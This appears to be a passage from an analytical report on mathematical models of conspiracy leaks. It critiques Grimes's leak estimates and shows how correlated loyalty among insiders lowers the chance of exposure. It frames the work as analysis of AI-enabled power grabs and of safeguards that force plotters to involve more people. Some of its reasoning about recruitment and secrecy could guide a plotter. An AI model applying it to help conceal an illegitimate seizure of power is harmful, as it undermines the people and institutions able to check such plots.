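# Correlated loyalty and the independence assumption in conspiracy leak estimates

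## How leak models turn a headcount into a chance of exposure

Conspiracy leak estimates are attempts to calculate how likely a secret plot is to come out, given how many people know about it and how long they must keep quiet. Most published estimates treat each additional person as a separate chance of betrayal, so doubling the size of a small plot roughly doubles its risk of exposure. This assumption simplifies the arithmetic, but plotters tend to choose people for their loyalty, watch them, and involve them so deeply that exposure would bring them all down. People in that position may all stay silent or all talk, so a model that treats their decisions as independent could misjudge the risk badly.

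This matters for AI-enabled power grabs, illegitimate seizures of power where AI systems do work that once required many cooperating people. A conventional coup needs officers, technicians and clerks, any of whom might warn somebody. If AI systems do part of that work, the plot needs fewer people, and how much protection is lost depends on how much each missing person would have added to the risk of exposure. This added risk also matters to anyone designing a safeguard that forces a plotter to involve more people, since requiring a second signature does little to endanger the secret if the second signatory would never talk.

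An insider is a person, or in some cases an AI system, who knows enough about a plot to expose it. A leak is a disclosure by an insider, deliberate or accidental, to someone outside the plot. Exposure happens when people able to act against the plot learn of it, and most models assume that one leak is enough. The leak probability, written p, is the chance that one insider leaks in a stated period, usually a year. Marginal risk is the increase in a plot's chance of exposure from adding one more insider.

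### The independent model

An insider who leaks with probability p in a year stays silent with probability 1 − p. Suppose that one insider's silence tells us nothing about whether another will stay silent. This is the independence assumption. The chance that two insiders both stay silent is then (1 − p) × (1 − p), and for N insiders it is

(1 − p)^N

If each of N insiders independently has a probability p of leaking in a given year, and one leak is enough to expose the conspiracy, the chance of exposure within a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Over t years the exponent becomes N × t, so the risk depends only on the number of people multiplied by the number of years. Ten insiders keeping a secret for twenty years run the same risk as two hundred keeping it for one.

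Adding an insider to a group of N raises the yearly chance of exposure by p × (1 − p)^N, which is the newcomer's leak probability multiplied by the chance that everybody else has kept quiet. If p is 1%, ten insiders face a 9.6% chance of exposure in a year, and an eleventh adds about 0.9 percentage points. With a hundred insiders the chance is 63%, and one more adds less than 0.4 points. With three hundred it is 95%, and one more adds about 0.05 points. Each added insider therefore raises the risk most in small plots, where the increase is close to p.

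Nobody disputes this as algebra. The trouble starts with finding a value for p, and with deciding whether independence is a tolerable simplification.

### Grimes's model and its three cases

The best-known attempt to supply numbers is David Robert Grimes's *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). To test four popular beliefs, Grimes asked how long each cover-up could have lasted if it were real. The beliefs were that NASA faked the moon landings, that climate change is a hoax, that health bodies hide the dangers of vaccines, and that drug companies suppress a cure for cancer.

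He assumes that conspirators are mostly dedicated to concealment, that a leak from any one of them ends the plot, and that outsiders play no part in uncovering it. From this he concludes that exposure is a "relatively rare and independent event", which allows him to use the Poisson process, the standard model for events that strike at random at a steady average rate. The chance of exposure by year t is then

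L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and φ is the plot's yearly hazard, meaning the rate at which exposure threatens it.

Grimes estimates p from three conspiracies that were exposed. He assumes that the chance of exposure, L, was at least one half by the time each one surfaced, sets L to 0.5, and solves for p. The first case is PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second is the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama from 1932 and withheld penicillin after doctors knew that it cured the disease. Peter Buxtun brought the study to public attention in 1972. The third is the FBI's forensic laboratory, where Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound testing in 1998.

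| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | Fitted p, per million per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes takes the lowest figure, 4.09 in a million, as the case most favourable to conspirators. At that rate, a plot can include about 2,500 people and keep its risk of exposure at or below 5% over five years. The limit falls to 1,257 people over ten years and 125 over a century.

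These limits mark the size at which the risk of exposure reaches one in twenty, which is far below the size at which exposure becomes likely. By the same formula and the same p, a plot of 1,000 people would have an even chance of lasting about 170 years. That fits poorly with the paper's abstract, which describes conspiracies of 1,000 or more as quickly becoming untenable. With the FBI figure for p, the same plot would have an even chance of lasting about three years, and the limit for a 5% risk over five years falls from about 2,500 people to 42. In a small plot, one more insider adds a yearly risk of about one in 245,000 on the PRISM figure and one in 4,000 on the FBI figure, so the paper's own figures give answers to the opening question that differ by a factor of sixty.

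The estimate also depends more than it seems to on the rule for fitting p. Grimes calls the fitted p a lower bound, but this is true only if each plot surfaced no earlier than the date by which it had an even chance of exposure. A single exposure isn't enough to tell a leaky organisation from a discreet one that had bad luck. If PRISM had only a 5% chance of exposure within six years and Snowden exposed it anyway, the true p would be about fourteen times smaller than the fitted one.

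### A ceiling on the yearly hazard

Grimes defines φ as the mean number of failures per year, but his formula for it, 1 − (1 − p)^N, gives the probability of at least one leak in a year. The two are nearly equal for small plots. The gap becomes large as the expected number of leaks approaches one a year, which at his p happens at around 245,000 people, because the mean can keep growing with N but a probability cannot exceed 1.

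In his largest case, Grimes counts 714,000 employees of eight drug companies as party to a suppressed cancer cure, and the formula gives 3.17 years until the chance of exposure reaches 95%. But if each insider independently had a 4.09 in a million chance of leaking per year, the group would produce nearly three leaks a year, and the chance of exposure would reach 95% after about one year. Under the yearly formula, even a plot that included everyone alive could not reach that level in less than three years. The error understates the chance of exposure, so correcting it does not help the theories that Grimes wanted to rebut. It does make the formula a poor measure of how much risk each new member adds to a very large group, since that added risk appears to be almost zero.

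The ceiling nearly disappeared in the follow-up, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021), which kept the same expression but counted time in weeks, with p scaled down to match. Grimes put the staff of the relevant drug companies at 886,640 and found a 95% chance of exposure after 45 weeks. The yearly version from 2016 would have given about 160 weeks for the same people, more than three times as long, even though changing the unit of time should not change the answer.

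Readers caught a different error within days of the first paper's publication. To model plots whose membership shrinks through death or removal, Grimes had put the current number of members into a formula that holds only when that number is constant. In his graph, the chance that a plot of 5,000 ageing conspirators had been exposed rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's site, pointed out that a cumulative probability cannot fall, and compared the curve to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes accepted the point the same day. His *Correction* (2016) replaced the product tφ with a running total of the hazard over time, so that every curve rises.

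The correction does not affect the results for groups of constant size, on which the paper's main conclusions rest. It does change one number, for a single event that needs no upkeep and conspirators aged 40 on average. Grimes originally wrote that the risk of exposure passes 5% at about 650 people. In the corrected version, it passes 5% within ten years at about 1,328 people. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the earlier one had no ten-year horizon.

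### Plots that nobody has exposed

All three of the conspiracies Grimes used had been exposed. As the philosopher David Coady has observed, he could hardly have used any others, because nobody can list the secrets that people are still keeping. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, builds on Coady's argument and concludes that the share of plots that surface is unknown. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, by the journalist Martin Robbins (2017), made the same complaint about the missing secrets soon after Grimes's paper appeared.

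Estimating p only from exposed plots can make the typical value look much too high. Suppose there are a hundred plots of 1,000 people each, half with the FBI laboratory's p and half with PRISM's, which is much lower. The formula predicts that after ten years about 44 of the plots with the higher p and two of the others will have been exposed. An investigator who studied those 46 would think the higher p was typical, although it applies to only half of all the plots and very few of those still running. Economists who study price-fixing cartels have the same problem, because they observe only the cartels that authorities discover. In *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, Harrington and Wei model how cartels form, collapse and are discovered, and use the model to put bounds on the bias. Nobody has done the equivalent for political plots in the exchanges over Grimes's paper.

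Grimes granted that a sample of exposed plots might push p too high. He replied that his other choices were so cautious that the true figure for most conspiracies is probably higher still, and added that even small ones such as Watergate were exposed quickly. But Watergate is another exposed plot, so using it as evidence repeats the sampling problem. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ross argues that a larger sample of exposed cases would not help. Members of plots that stay hidden may face harsher penalties for talking or take more care over whom they tell, and these differences would keep their plots out of the sample.

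The small sample is a separate weakness. Commenters on the journal's site objected that nobody can derive a general p from three cases when one result is more than fifty times the other two. Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, replied that three estimates are better than none and that Grimes used the lowest. That is a fair defence of publishing the paper, but it gives little reason to rely on the number.

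Coady's second argument is that a plot may need secrecy only until it has achieved its purpose, so one that is exposed later has not necessarily failed. For a seizure of power, this considerably shortens the time the secret has to last. A plot of 1,000 people that needs six months of secrecy has about a 0.2% chance of exposure in that time at Grimes's lowest p and about a 10% chance at his highest.

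### Whose silence the headcount measures

The 30,000 people in the PRISM row are the entire staff of the NSA. Robbins noted that this includes everyone from the director to the janitor, while the number who knew might have been in the hundreds or the tens. The Tuskegee figure is the present-day officer corps of the whole Public Health Service, and the FBI figure is a modern estimate of all forensic staff, although only 28 examiners did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. Grimes acknowledges that these are overestimates, which he chose because a larger N yields a smaller p and so makes a secret look easier to keep. Using only the 28 examiners, the same calculation gives a p of about 4,400 in a million, roughly a thousand times the PRISM figure.

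In *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, Dentith accepts Grimes's generosity to the conspirators in fitting the model but objects to how he then tests theories with it. Grimes again counts everybody, which for the moon landings means all 411,000 people at NASA, and at this stage a high count works against the conspirators. Dentith argues that Grimes confuses the size of a conspiracy with its structure, because a plot can involve a large organisation while only a few people know its aim and the rest help without realising it. Hagen guesses that a few hundred people might have been in a position to give away a faked landing, which would make Grimes's count too high by a factor of a thousand.

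The two overcounts partly cancel, and neither critic gives this enough weight. If one employee in a hundred is an insider in both the fitted case and the tested one, the true N is a hundred times smaller and the true p a hundred times larger, so the expected number of leaks stays the same. The method goes wrong when the fractions differ. The error is most severe when someone applies the fitted p, which is a rate per employee, to a plot whose members are all insiders, because that requires a rate per insider. Ross's calculation for small plots illustrates this error. Under Grimes's formula, a conspiracy of 100 people, such as a coup by a hundred officers, would have only a 4% chance of exposure in a century and would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95% chance.

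Grimes defends the large counts by arguing that anyone who handles the data would notice a fraud, so the whole scientific field must either join the deception or expose it. In 2021 he used the same argument against the suggestion that a COVID-19 plot could be compartmentalised, with each participant seeing only a fragment. Hagen doubts that scientists check one another so thoroughly, particularly when a false result is one they expected and welcome. The dispute hardly matters for power grabs, because Grimes concedes in the 2016 paper that political and social conspiracies might confine knowledge to a few people.

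Dentith argues that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator: Snowden discovered the surveillance, Buxtun was a worried official in the health service, and Whitehurst was checking other people's work. Dentith infers that the cases don't capture what Grimes set out to measure. Hagen thinks this goes slightly too far, because all three men worked inside the institutions concerned and Grimes could reasonably count them for that reason. They also qualify as insiders by the definition used here, because they knew enough to expose the plot. Dentith's objection does change the meaning of p, because p is estimated from cases in which somebody in a large organisation came across wrongdoing he never agreed to and reported it. People whom a leader has picked for a plot might leak far less often, and the paper has no figures for them.

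### Leaks that exposed nothing

Grimes treats the first leak as fatal, but Hagen replies that in Grimes's own cases people spoke up repeatedly before anything changed. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed information before Snowden did. Newspapers reported some of it and Congress took an interest, but the programme continued. Buxtun tried several times to stop the Tuskegee study before he succeeded, and a group that included Bill Jenkins, an employee of the Public Health Service, sent an editorial about it to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* without result. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors. Hagen thinks the proof Snowden brought is why he succeeded where the others had not.

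If Hagen is right, the "years to exposure" in the table measure the time to the first disclosure that people believed and acted on, and the first leak came sooner. The fitted p is then the chance that an insider leaks multiplied by the chance that the leak leads to exposure. Insiders would therefore leak more often than 4.09 in a million suggests, because not every leak leads to exposure. Some of Hagen's other examples are weaker. He cites supposed confessions to the Kennedy assassination, but a confession that may well be false is little evidence of what happens to true ones.

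Lee Basham, a philosopher whom both Dentith and Hagen draw on, argues that leaks might fail because the people at the top of hierarchical institutions are practiced at controlling information and can co-opt or discredit those who speak. He also writes of "toxic truths", evidence so damaging to public trust that editors and officials decline to pass it on. Hagen calls these considerations far from decisive, and Basham doesn't estimate how often such suppression succeeds. Still, Basham's points suggest that the chance of a leak being believed depends on who the plotters are, which a single p for all conspiracies cannot reflect.

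Hagen also disputes the Tuskegee dates. Grimes counts from 1947, when withholding penicillin made the study unethical in his view. Hagen counts from 1932, because the doctors were already deceiving their patients, so the secret lasted 40 years rather than 25. This change lowers the Tuskegee p to about 2.6 in a million, which would replace PRISM as the lowest estimate and raise the limit for a 5% risk over five years to nearly 4,000 people. The longer duration doesn't refute the model, although Hagen claims it does because a conspiracy of several thousand people lasted 40 years. With Grimes's own p, a plot of 6,700 people has about a one-in-three chance of lasting that long. The precedent does count against the way Grimes summarised his results.

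### The assumption that leaks are independent

Most of these objections concern the size of p or N, and better data might settle some of them. Ross objects to the structure of Grimes's argument. Grimes assumes that conspirators are dedicated, that any leak exposes the conspiracy, and that outsiders don't detect it, and concludes that leaks are rare and independent. Ross points out that dedication makes leaks rare but doesn't affect whether they are independent, and that the other two assumptions support neither claim.

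Ross gives two reasons to think that independence fails. First, someone who has kept a secret for ten years is more likely to keep it for an eleventh than a new recruit is to keep it for a first, so the years are not independent trials. Second, some members of a hierarchy can threaten others, and as long as the members making threats stay loyal, those beneath them have more reason to keep quiet. Ross allows that independence could still be a useful idealisation, as many false assumptions are, but finds nothing in Grimes's paper to show that real plots come close to it.

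Grimes's paper contains the beginnings of a different model. He writes that p will vary markedly between conspiracies depending on how invested their members are. This fits the philosopher Charles Pigden's definition of a "defectible" conspiracy, which appears in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, as one whose members lose little and gain a lot by defecting. Grimes also considers a plot that kills or otherwise removes its members, and expects the survivors to panic, so that everyone's p rises as the removals continue. This is a common factor, meaning something that changes all insiders' leak probabilities together. But he fixes its path in advance, and the leaks remain independent once p is known for each year. He suggests that agent-based models, which simulate interactions between individuals with different traits and motives, might capture these internal pressures better.

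Grimes does not take up the suggestion in his 2021 paper. He lets the number of conspirators grow, using the weekly count of COVID-19 publications as a guide to how many researchers would have to be complicit. This sharply shortens the time to exposure for some plots. The chance of exposure reaches 95% after 740 weeks if only public health bodies are involved, but after 97 weeks if researchers are included. The rest of the model is essentially unchanged, including the assumption that a single leak exposes the plot and the best-case p from 2016. Grimes now states explicitly that the process is "memoryless", so a plot's past silence has no bearing on its future. He tests the results by varying p across two orders of magnitude and the number of conspirators from 25,000 to a million. Both tests still assume that insiders leak independently, though correlation between them can change a plot's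 chance of exposure even when N and the average p stay the same.

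## What correlation does to the chance of exposure

A factor shared by all insiders, such as a creed or a screening process, can affect the chance that a secret leaks in two ways. It can raise or lower the average leak probability, and it can make insiders act alike, so that they mostly stay silent together or talk together. The two effects are easy to confuse because a loyal group may well have both a low average and a high correlation, but they matter most at different group sizes.

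Suppose a leader halves every insider's leak probability, from 2% a year to 1%, and nothing else links the insiders. The independent formula still holds with the smaller p, and the yearly chance of exposure for a group of 50 falls from 64% to 39%. Now suppose the average stays at 2%, but the leader relies on a creed that keeps nearly everyone silent in some groups and restrains nobody in others. An outsider who can't tell which kind of group this is should expect the 50 people to behave alike, and should put the chance of exposure well below 64%, even though the average insider is as likely to leak as before.

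This kind of correlation depends on what the outsider knows. An outsider who knew the group's true leak probability, p, would learn nothing more about the other insiders from one insider's silence. The sixtyfold spread in Grimes's fitted values of p is some evidence that p varies from plot to plot, though three cases are too few to show by how much.

### Why a shared leak probability favours silence

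Let θ be the leak probability shared by the insiders of one plot, and suppose that an outsider knows only p, the average of θ over plots of this kind. For a given θ the insiders decide independently, so the chance that all N stay silent is (1 − θ)^N. The outsider has to average this chance over the possible values of θ, and this average is written E[(1 − θ)^N].

For two or more insiders, (1 − θ)^N is a convex function of θ, meaning that its graph curves upward and never dips below any of its tangent lines. The tangent at θ = p gives

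(1 − θ)^N ≥ (1 − p)^N − N(1 − p)^(N−1) × (θ − p)

Now average both sides. The last term vanishes, because θ equals p on average, which leaves

E[(1 − θ)^N] ≥ (1 − p)^N

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The right-hand side is the chance of silence under independence. The two sides are equal only if θ doesn't vary, so for a fixed average p, any uncertainty about the shared leak probability θ raises the chance that nobody leaks.

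Suppose θ is 0 in half of all groups and 4% in the other half. If θ were 2% in every group, a group of 50 would have a 36% chance of staying silent for a year. When θ is split this way, groups with θ = 0 are certain to stay silent, a gain of 64 percentage points, while groups with θ = 4% have a 13% chance, a loss of only 23. The average chance of silence therefore rises to 56%, and the chance of exposure falls from 64% to 44%, a drop of almost a third. In such a model, the correlation between two insiders is the variance of θ divided by p(1 − p), so a correlation of only 0.02 is enough to produce this drop.

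*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses the same inequality to explain why a language model that attempts each problem many times solves fewer problems than independence predicts. One model in the paper was right on 27% of its attempts at a set of competition mathematics problems. If every problem had been equally hard, 15 attempts at each would have solved 99% of them, but after 10,000 attempts at each, 2% remained unsolved. The attempts did not influence one another, but attempts at the same problem were correlated because some problems were much harder than others. The loyalty of insiders who never discuss the secret can be correlated in the same way, because they belong to the same plot.

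Variation in loyalty lowers the chance of exposure only if it is between groups. If each insider is loyal or leaky regardless of the others, their decisions remain independent and the chance of exposure doesn't fall. For a given average leak probability, it rises slightly. If five of ten insiders never leak and the other five each leak with probability 4%, the chance of exposure is 18.5%, compared with 18.3% if all ten each leak with probability 2%.

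The result also holds when insiders have different leak probabilities and share several overlapping common factors. *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) defines a broader form of positive dependence, called association. Variables are associated if any two quantities that never fall when the variables rise have a covariance of zero or more. In *STK3405*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Oslo, Huseby and Dahl prove that if the lifetimes of a machine's parts are associated, the chance that every part outlasts a given time is at least the product of the separate chances. The theorem applies to insiders if the time until each one leaks replaces the lifetime of a part.

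Negative dependence raises the chance of exposure instead. Models with a shared probability cannot produce it, but it can occur in finite groups, as *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* points out. If one insider's leak ruled out a leak by anyone else that year, exposure would be certain for 50 insiders at 2% each. If all 50 acted as one person, the chance would be 2%. Headcount and average p alone therefore place the chance only somewhere between 2% and 100%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of composed systems, likewise finds that bounds that assume nothing about dependence are too weak to be useful.

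The same paper distinguishes systems that need every part to work from systems in which one part backs up another. Under positive dependence, assuming independence underestimates the reliability of a system that needs every part and overestimates the reliability of one with backups. A plot needs every insider to stay silent, while a defender needs only one to speak, so for the defender the insiders are backups for one another. Assuming independence therefore leads both plotter and defender to overestimate the chance of exposure, making the plotter too cautious and the defender too confident.

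### The beta-binomial model

Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the effect. Its size depends on how θ varies, and a common choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The number of leaks in a group then follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution. Its average is p = α/(α + β) and its correlation is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1), so

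α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

Take p = 0.02 and ρ = 0.1, which are illustrative values and not measurements of any real group. Then α = 0.18 and β = 8.82. The chance that N insiders all stay silent is a product with one factor for each of them:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

The first insider stays silent with probability 8.82/9, or 98%. If that happens, the second stays silent with probability 9.82/10, or 98.2%, and the third with probability 10.82/11, or 98.4%. Each silence is modest evidence that the group is a firm one. After N insiders have stayed silent, the chance that the next one leaks is

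α/(α + β + N) = p(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + Nρ)

If everyone before them has stayed silent, the chance that the next insider leaks falls from 2% for the first insider to 0.95% after ten insiders have stayed silent and 0.31% after fifty. Multiplying this chance by the probability that everyone so far has stayed silent gives the marginal risk, which is how much the next insider adds to the total chance of exposure.

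| Insiders | Exposure if independent | Exposure if ρ = 0.1 | Next insider adds, if independent | Next insider adds, if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 8% | 1.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 18% | 13% | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 50 | 64% | 29% | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 52% | under 0.001 points | 0.02 points |

Under correlation, the 51st insider adds about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of exposure, compared with 0.7 under independence. But beyond about 180 insiders, the next person adds more risk under correlation than under independence, because an independent group of that size is already almost certain to be exposed within the year.

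In very small plots, the insiders' average yearly chance of leaking matters more than the correlation between them. For five people, a correlation of 0.1 lowers the yearly chance of exposure only from about 10% to 8%, while halving the average to 1% and keeping the insiders independent lowers it to 5%. For 500 people, the correlation matters more. Halving the average of an independent group leaves the chance of exposure at 99%, while a correlation of 0.1 with the original average lowers it to 52%. Even in a five-person plot, though, adding a sixth member increases the risk by a third less than independence implies, so the correlation is more noticeable when deciding whether to recruit one more person than when estimating the total risk.

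*The Statistical Compass* (2026) derives the same distribution from a Pólya urn containing balls for "leak" and "silence". Someone draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same kind, which makes that kind more likely on the next draw. In this version the dependence comes from reinforcement, as if one person's silence strengthened the next person's, while in the earlier version it comes from a hidden quality that all members share. Both give identical probabilities, so an investigator could not tell which was at work from a record of who leaked and who didn't.

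The illustrative values imply large differences between groups. In about 46% of groups, each insider would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in a year, while in about 5% of groups the chance would exceed one in ten. Nobody can check directly that real groups vary in this way. *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables* (2020) identifies two assumptions behind the beta-binomial that data from finite groups cannot verify: that the group could in principle be extended endlessly with similar members, and that the hidden probability follows a beta curve. The second assumption matters a great deal for large plots.

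### Groups that may be wholly solid

Under the beta-binomial, the chance of exposure always approaches certainty as more people join, but extremely slowly. With the illustrative values, the chance of exposure within a year reaches 95% only at about 140 million insiders, compared with 149 insiders if they were independent. The larger figure is unreliable because it depends entirely on how many groups the beta curve gives a leak probability extremely close to zero.

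A model with two types of group makes that assumption explicit. With probability π the whole group is solid and no member would ever leak. Otherwise each member leaks independently with probability q. The chance of exposure is

(1 − π) × [1 − (1 − q)^N]

The bracket is at most 1, so the chance of exposure is at most 1 − π, however many people join. Bay and Yearick derive the same limit for language models. If a model has no chance of solving some share of the problems, more attempts cannot raise its success rate above the remaining share.

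Setting q = p + ρ(1 − p) and π = 1 − p/q gives this model the same average and correlation as the beta-binomial. With p = 0.02 and ρ = 0.1, q is 11.8% and π is 83%. The yearly chance of exposure is then 8% for five insiders and 12% for ten, almost the same as under the beta-binomial. For 50 insiders it is 17%, compared with 29% under the beta-binomial, and for 500 it is still 17%, compared with 52%.

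For two insiders, p and ρ determine the chance of exposure exactly, and for five or ten they very nearly do. For hundreds they don't, so an estimate of ρ taken from pairs of people can't be used to tell whether a large plot is likely to come out. That depends on how many groups are so loyal that their members almost never talk. More data may not help if the model has the wrong form. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* reports that a reliability guarantee built on a fitted model of dependence can miss the truth entirely, and that collecting more data does not fix it.

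In the two-type model, the ceiling on the chance of exposure applies only while every newcomer belongs to the same solid group. An outsider who has a 2% chance of leaking and does not share the group's ties raises the chance of exposure by 2% of the remaining chance of secrecy, no matter how solid the others are. If 50 insiders have an 83% chance of keeping quiet for the year, that outsider adds about 1.7 percentage points to the chance of exposure, while a 51st member of the group would add about 0.004.

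### The equivalent number of independent insiders

The equivalent number of independent insiders puts the effect of correlation on a scale of people. Call it ν (nu). It is the number of independent insiders, with the same average p, who would face the same chance of exposure as the actual group:

1 − (1 − p)^ν = chance of exposure

In the beta-binomial example, 50 insiders have a 70.6% chance of all staying silent. Dividing the logarithm of 0.706 by the logarithm of 0.98 gives ν = 17, so the 50 correlated insiders endanger the secret as much as 17 independent ones would. Five correlated insiders are equivalent to about four independent ones, ten to seven, and 500 to 37.

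Plant scientists Madden and Hughes (1999) developed this measure in *An Effective Sample Size for Predicting Plant Disease Incidence* to predict how many plants had at least one diseased leaf when disease clusters on particular plants. It is the number of independent leaves that would give a plant the same chance of being free of disease. A diseased leaf corresponds to an insider who leaks, and a healthy plant corresponds to a plot that stays secret. RDocumentation, a reference site for the programming language R, gives their relation in the same form as the equation above.

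Survey statisticians have a better-known formula for the effective size of a correlated group, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). For 50 insiders and ρ = 0.1 it gives 8.5, about half the equivalent number. Madden and Hughes note that their number generally lies between the survey figure and the true headcount. The survey formula is for estimating an average, such as the share of people who would leak, which 50 correlated respondents would reveal about as precisely as 8.5 independent ones. Exposure depends instead on whether at least one person leaks, so putting 8.5 into the independent formula understates the chance of exposure, giving 16% when the correlated model gives 29%.

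The gap widens as the group grows. The survey figure can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 in this example, while the equivalent number keeps rising and reaches 37 at 500 insiders. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) gives another example of how the effective sample size depends on the analysis. In it, 1,000 rows of clustered text data held as much information as 217 independent observations for estimating the median, and as much as 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

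In the formulas, ρ is the correlation between insiders' decisions to leak, which can differ widely from the correlation between their attitudes. Suppose that discontent within a group is bell-shaped, with a correlation of 0.6 between members, and that only the most discontented 1% of people leak. Noonan calculates that the correlation between two members' decisions would then be only about 0.18. With other distributions, decisions can be more correlated than attitudes. In one of Noonan's examples, the scores are uncorrelated, but the events of crossing a threshold have a correlation of 0.44. A survey showing that conspirators think alike would therefore not be enough by itself to determine how far their leaks would coincide.

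### Fitting a large plot and predicting a small one

With the average p held fixed, independence exaggerates the risk. Fitting p to an exposed plot, as Grimes did, can turn the error round.

The shared-hazard model makes this easy to see. It comes from demography, where researchers use it for populations whose members differ in frailty, and Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, set out its formulas. Applied to plots, it gives each plot its own hazard, the rate at which each of its insiders tends to leak, and assumes that these hazards follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. The chance that N insiders all stay silent is

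(1 + vmN)^(−1/v)

where m is the average hazard per insider over the period in question, and v measures how much plots differ (the variance of the hazard divided by the square of its average). As v shrinks towards zero, the formula approaches the independent case, e^(−mN). With m = 0.02 and v = 4.9, which corresponds to ρ = 0.1, a group of 50 has a 30% chance of exposure, close to the 29% from the beta-binomial.

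Both versions can be fitted to the same assumption, that a secret shared by 30,000 people had an even chance of coming out over some period. This is roughly how Grimes treated PRISM. Under independence, m must be 0.000023, which gives a plot of 20 people about a 0.05% chance of exposure over the same period. In the correlated version with v = 10, 1 + 300,000m must equal 2^10, or 1,024, so m is 0.0034. For 20 people, the chance of silence is then 1.682^(−0.1), or about 95%, and the chance of exposure is about 5%, more than a hundred times the independent figure.

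This happens because 30,000 strongly correlated people would often keep quiet even if the average insider were fairly leaky. The average hazard has to be almost 150 times higher than under independence to give such a group even odds of exposure, and a small plot has little correlation to offset that higher hazard. The two versions agree at 30,000 people, the size used for the fit, but the independent version gives a lower chance of exposure for smaller groups and a higher chance for larger ones. At 300,000 people, it gives 99.9%, compared with about 60% for the correlated version.

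The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Setting v = 10 is an extreme assumption made for illustration, since it means that more than half of all plots have a hazard below a hundredth of the average. With v = 5 the figure for 20 people falls to 0.4%, and with v = 2 it falls to 0.1%, only about twice the independent estimate. Even with v = 10, the correlation ρ between two insiders' decisions is just 0.03, so a correlation that looks weak can go with very large differences between plots when leaks are rare.

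Small plots may therefore be considerably more likely to be exposed than Grimes's fitted p implies, even without correcting his headcounts. By contrast, measuring how often individual insiders leak and scaling that rate up to a large organisation would overstate the chance of exposure.

### What past silence reveals

If some plots are persistently more likely to leak than others, a year without a leak is evidence that a plot is one of the less leak-prone ones. In Grimes's memoryless model, it has no bearing on later years. With ten insiders, the same illustrative values of p = 0.02 and ρ = 0.1, and a hidden leak probability that stays the same for each group from year to year, the chance of exposure in the first year is 13%. If the secret survives, the chance is 7.5% in the second year, and after five years without a leak it is 2.8% in the sixth. Under independence it would be 18% every year.

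Leaky plots come to light early, so the remaining plots are increasingly those least likely to leak, even though no insider in this model grows more loyal with time. Demographers see the same pattern in death rates. Vaupel and Missov write that "frailer individuals die out first". In their model, the average hazard among survivors is the initial average divided by 1 + vH, where H is the hazard that an average member has accumulated so far.

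They also show that when one population's hazard starts as a fixed multiple of another's, the average hazards of the survivors converge. Suppose that insiders in one class of plots leak twice as often as those in another, with m = 0.02 in the quieter class and v = 4.9 in both. After 50 insider-years without a leak, such as ten people keeping quiet for five years, the surviving plots in the leakier class would have an average hazard only about 9% higher than those in the quieter class. Long-lived secrets are a poor guide to how leaky such plots were at the start.

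Two conditions limit how much this should reassure a plotter. First, the common factor has to last. Over ten years, 50 insiders accumulate 500 insider-years, and if their hidden leak probability never changes, the chance of exposure is 52%. If it changes at random each year, because leaders, fortunes or beliefs change, the yearly risk stays at 29% and the chance over ten years is 97%. Second, past silence is evidence only about people who share the factor that produced it, so twenty years without a leak among old comrades is weak evidence about whether a technician who joined last month will leak.

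### When exposure takes more than one leak

Hagen's history of ignored disclosures suggests that a single leak often isn't enough to expose a plot. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models a related idea in Britain's National Health Service. Except in the most serious or trivial cases, managers in the model accept a whistleblower's report only if a large enough share of colleagues support it. When exposure needs this kind of corroboration, correlation can make it more likely, because if one person talks, others are more likely to talk too.

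With 50 insiders, an average p of 0.02 and ρ of 0.1, the beta-binomial gives these chances of reaching a required number of leaks within a year:

| Leaks needed | Independent | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 29% |
| 2 | 26% | 18% |
| 3 | 8% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 7% |

The expected number of leaks is one in both columns. Correlation concentrates the leaks in fewer groups, so most groups have none and a few have many. In this example, it still lowers the risk of exposure when two leaks are enough to expose the group, but raises it when three or more are needed. If outsiders would believe the story only once a tenth of the insiders had confirmed it, the correlated group would be about 20 times as likely as the independent group to be exposed.

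In smaller groups the reversal comes sooner. Ten correlated insiders have a 4.4% chance of producing at least two leaks in a year, against 1.6% for ten independent ones. If at least one of the ten talks, the chance that another does so in the same year is about a third, compared with one in eleven for independent insiders. These figures cover a whole year, so they don't show whether the second leak would back up the first before the plot succeeds or its leaders discredit the person who spoke.

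## Vetting and shared ideology

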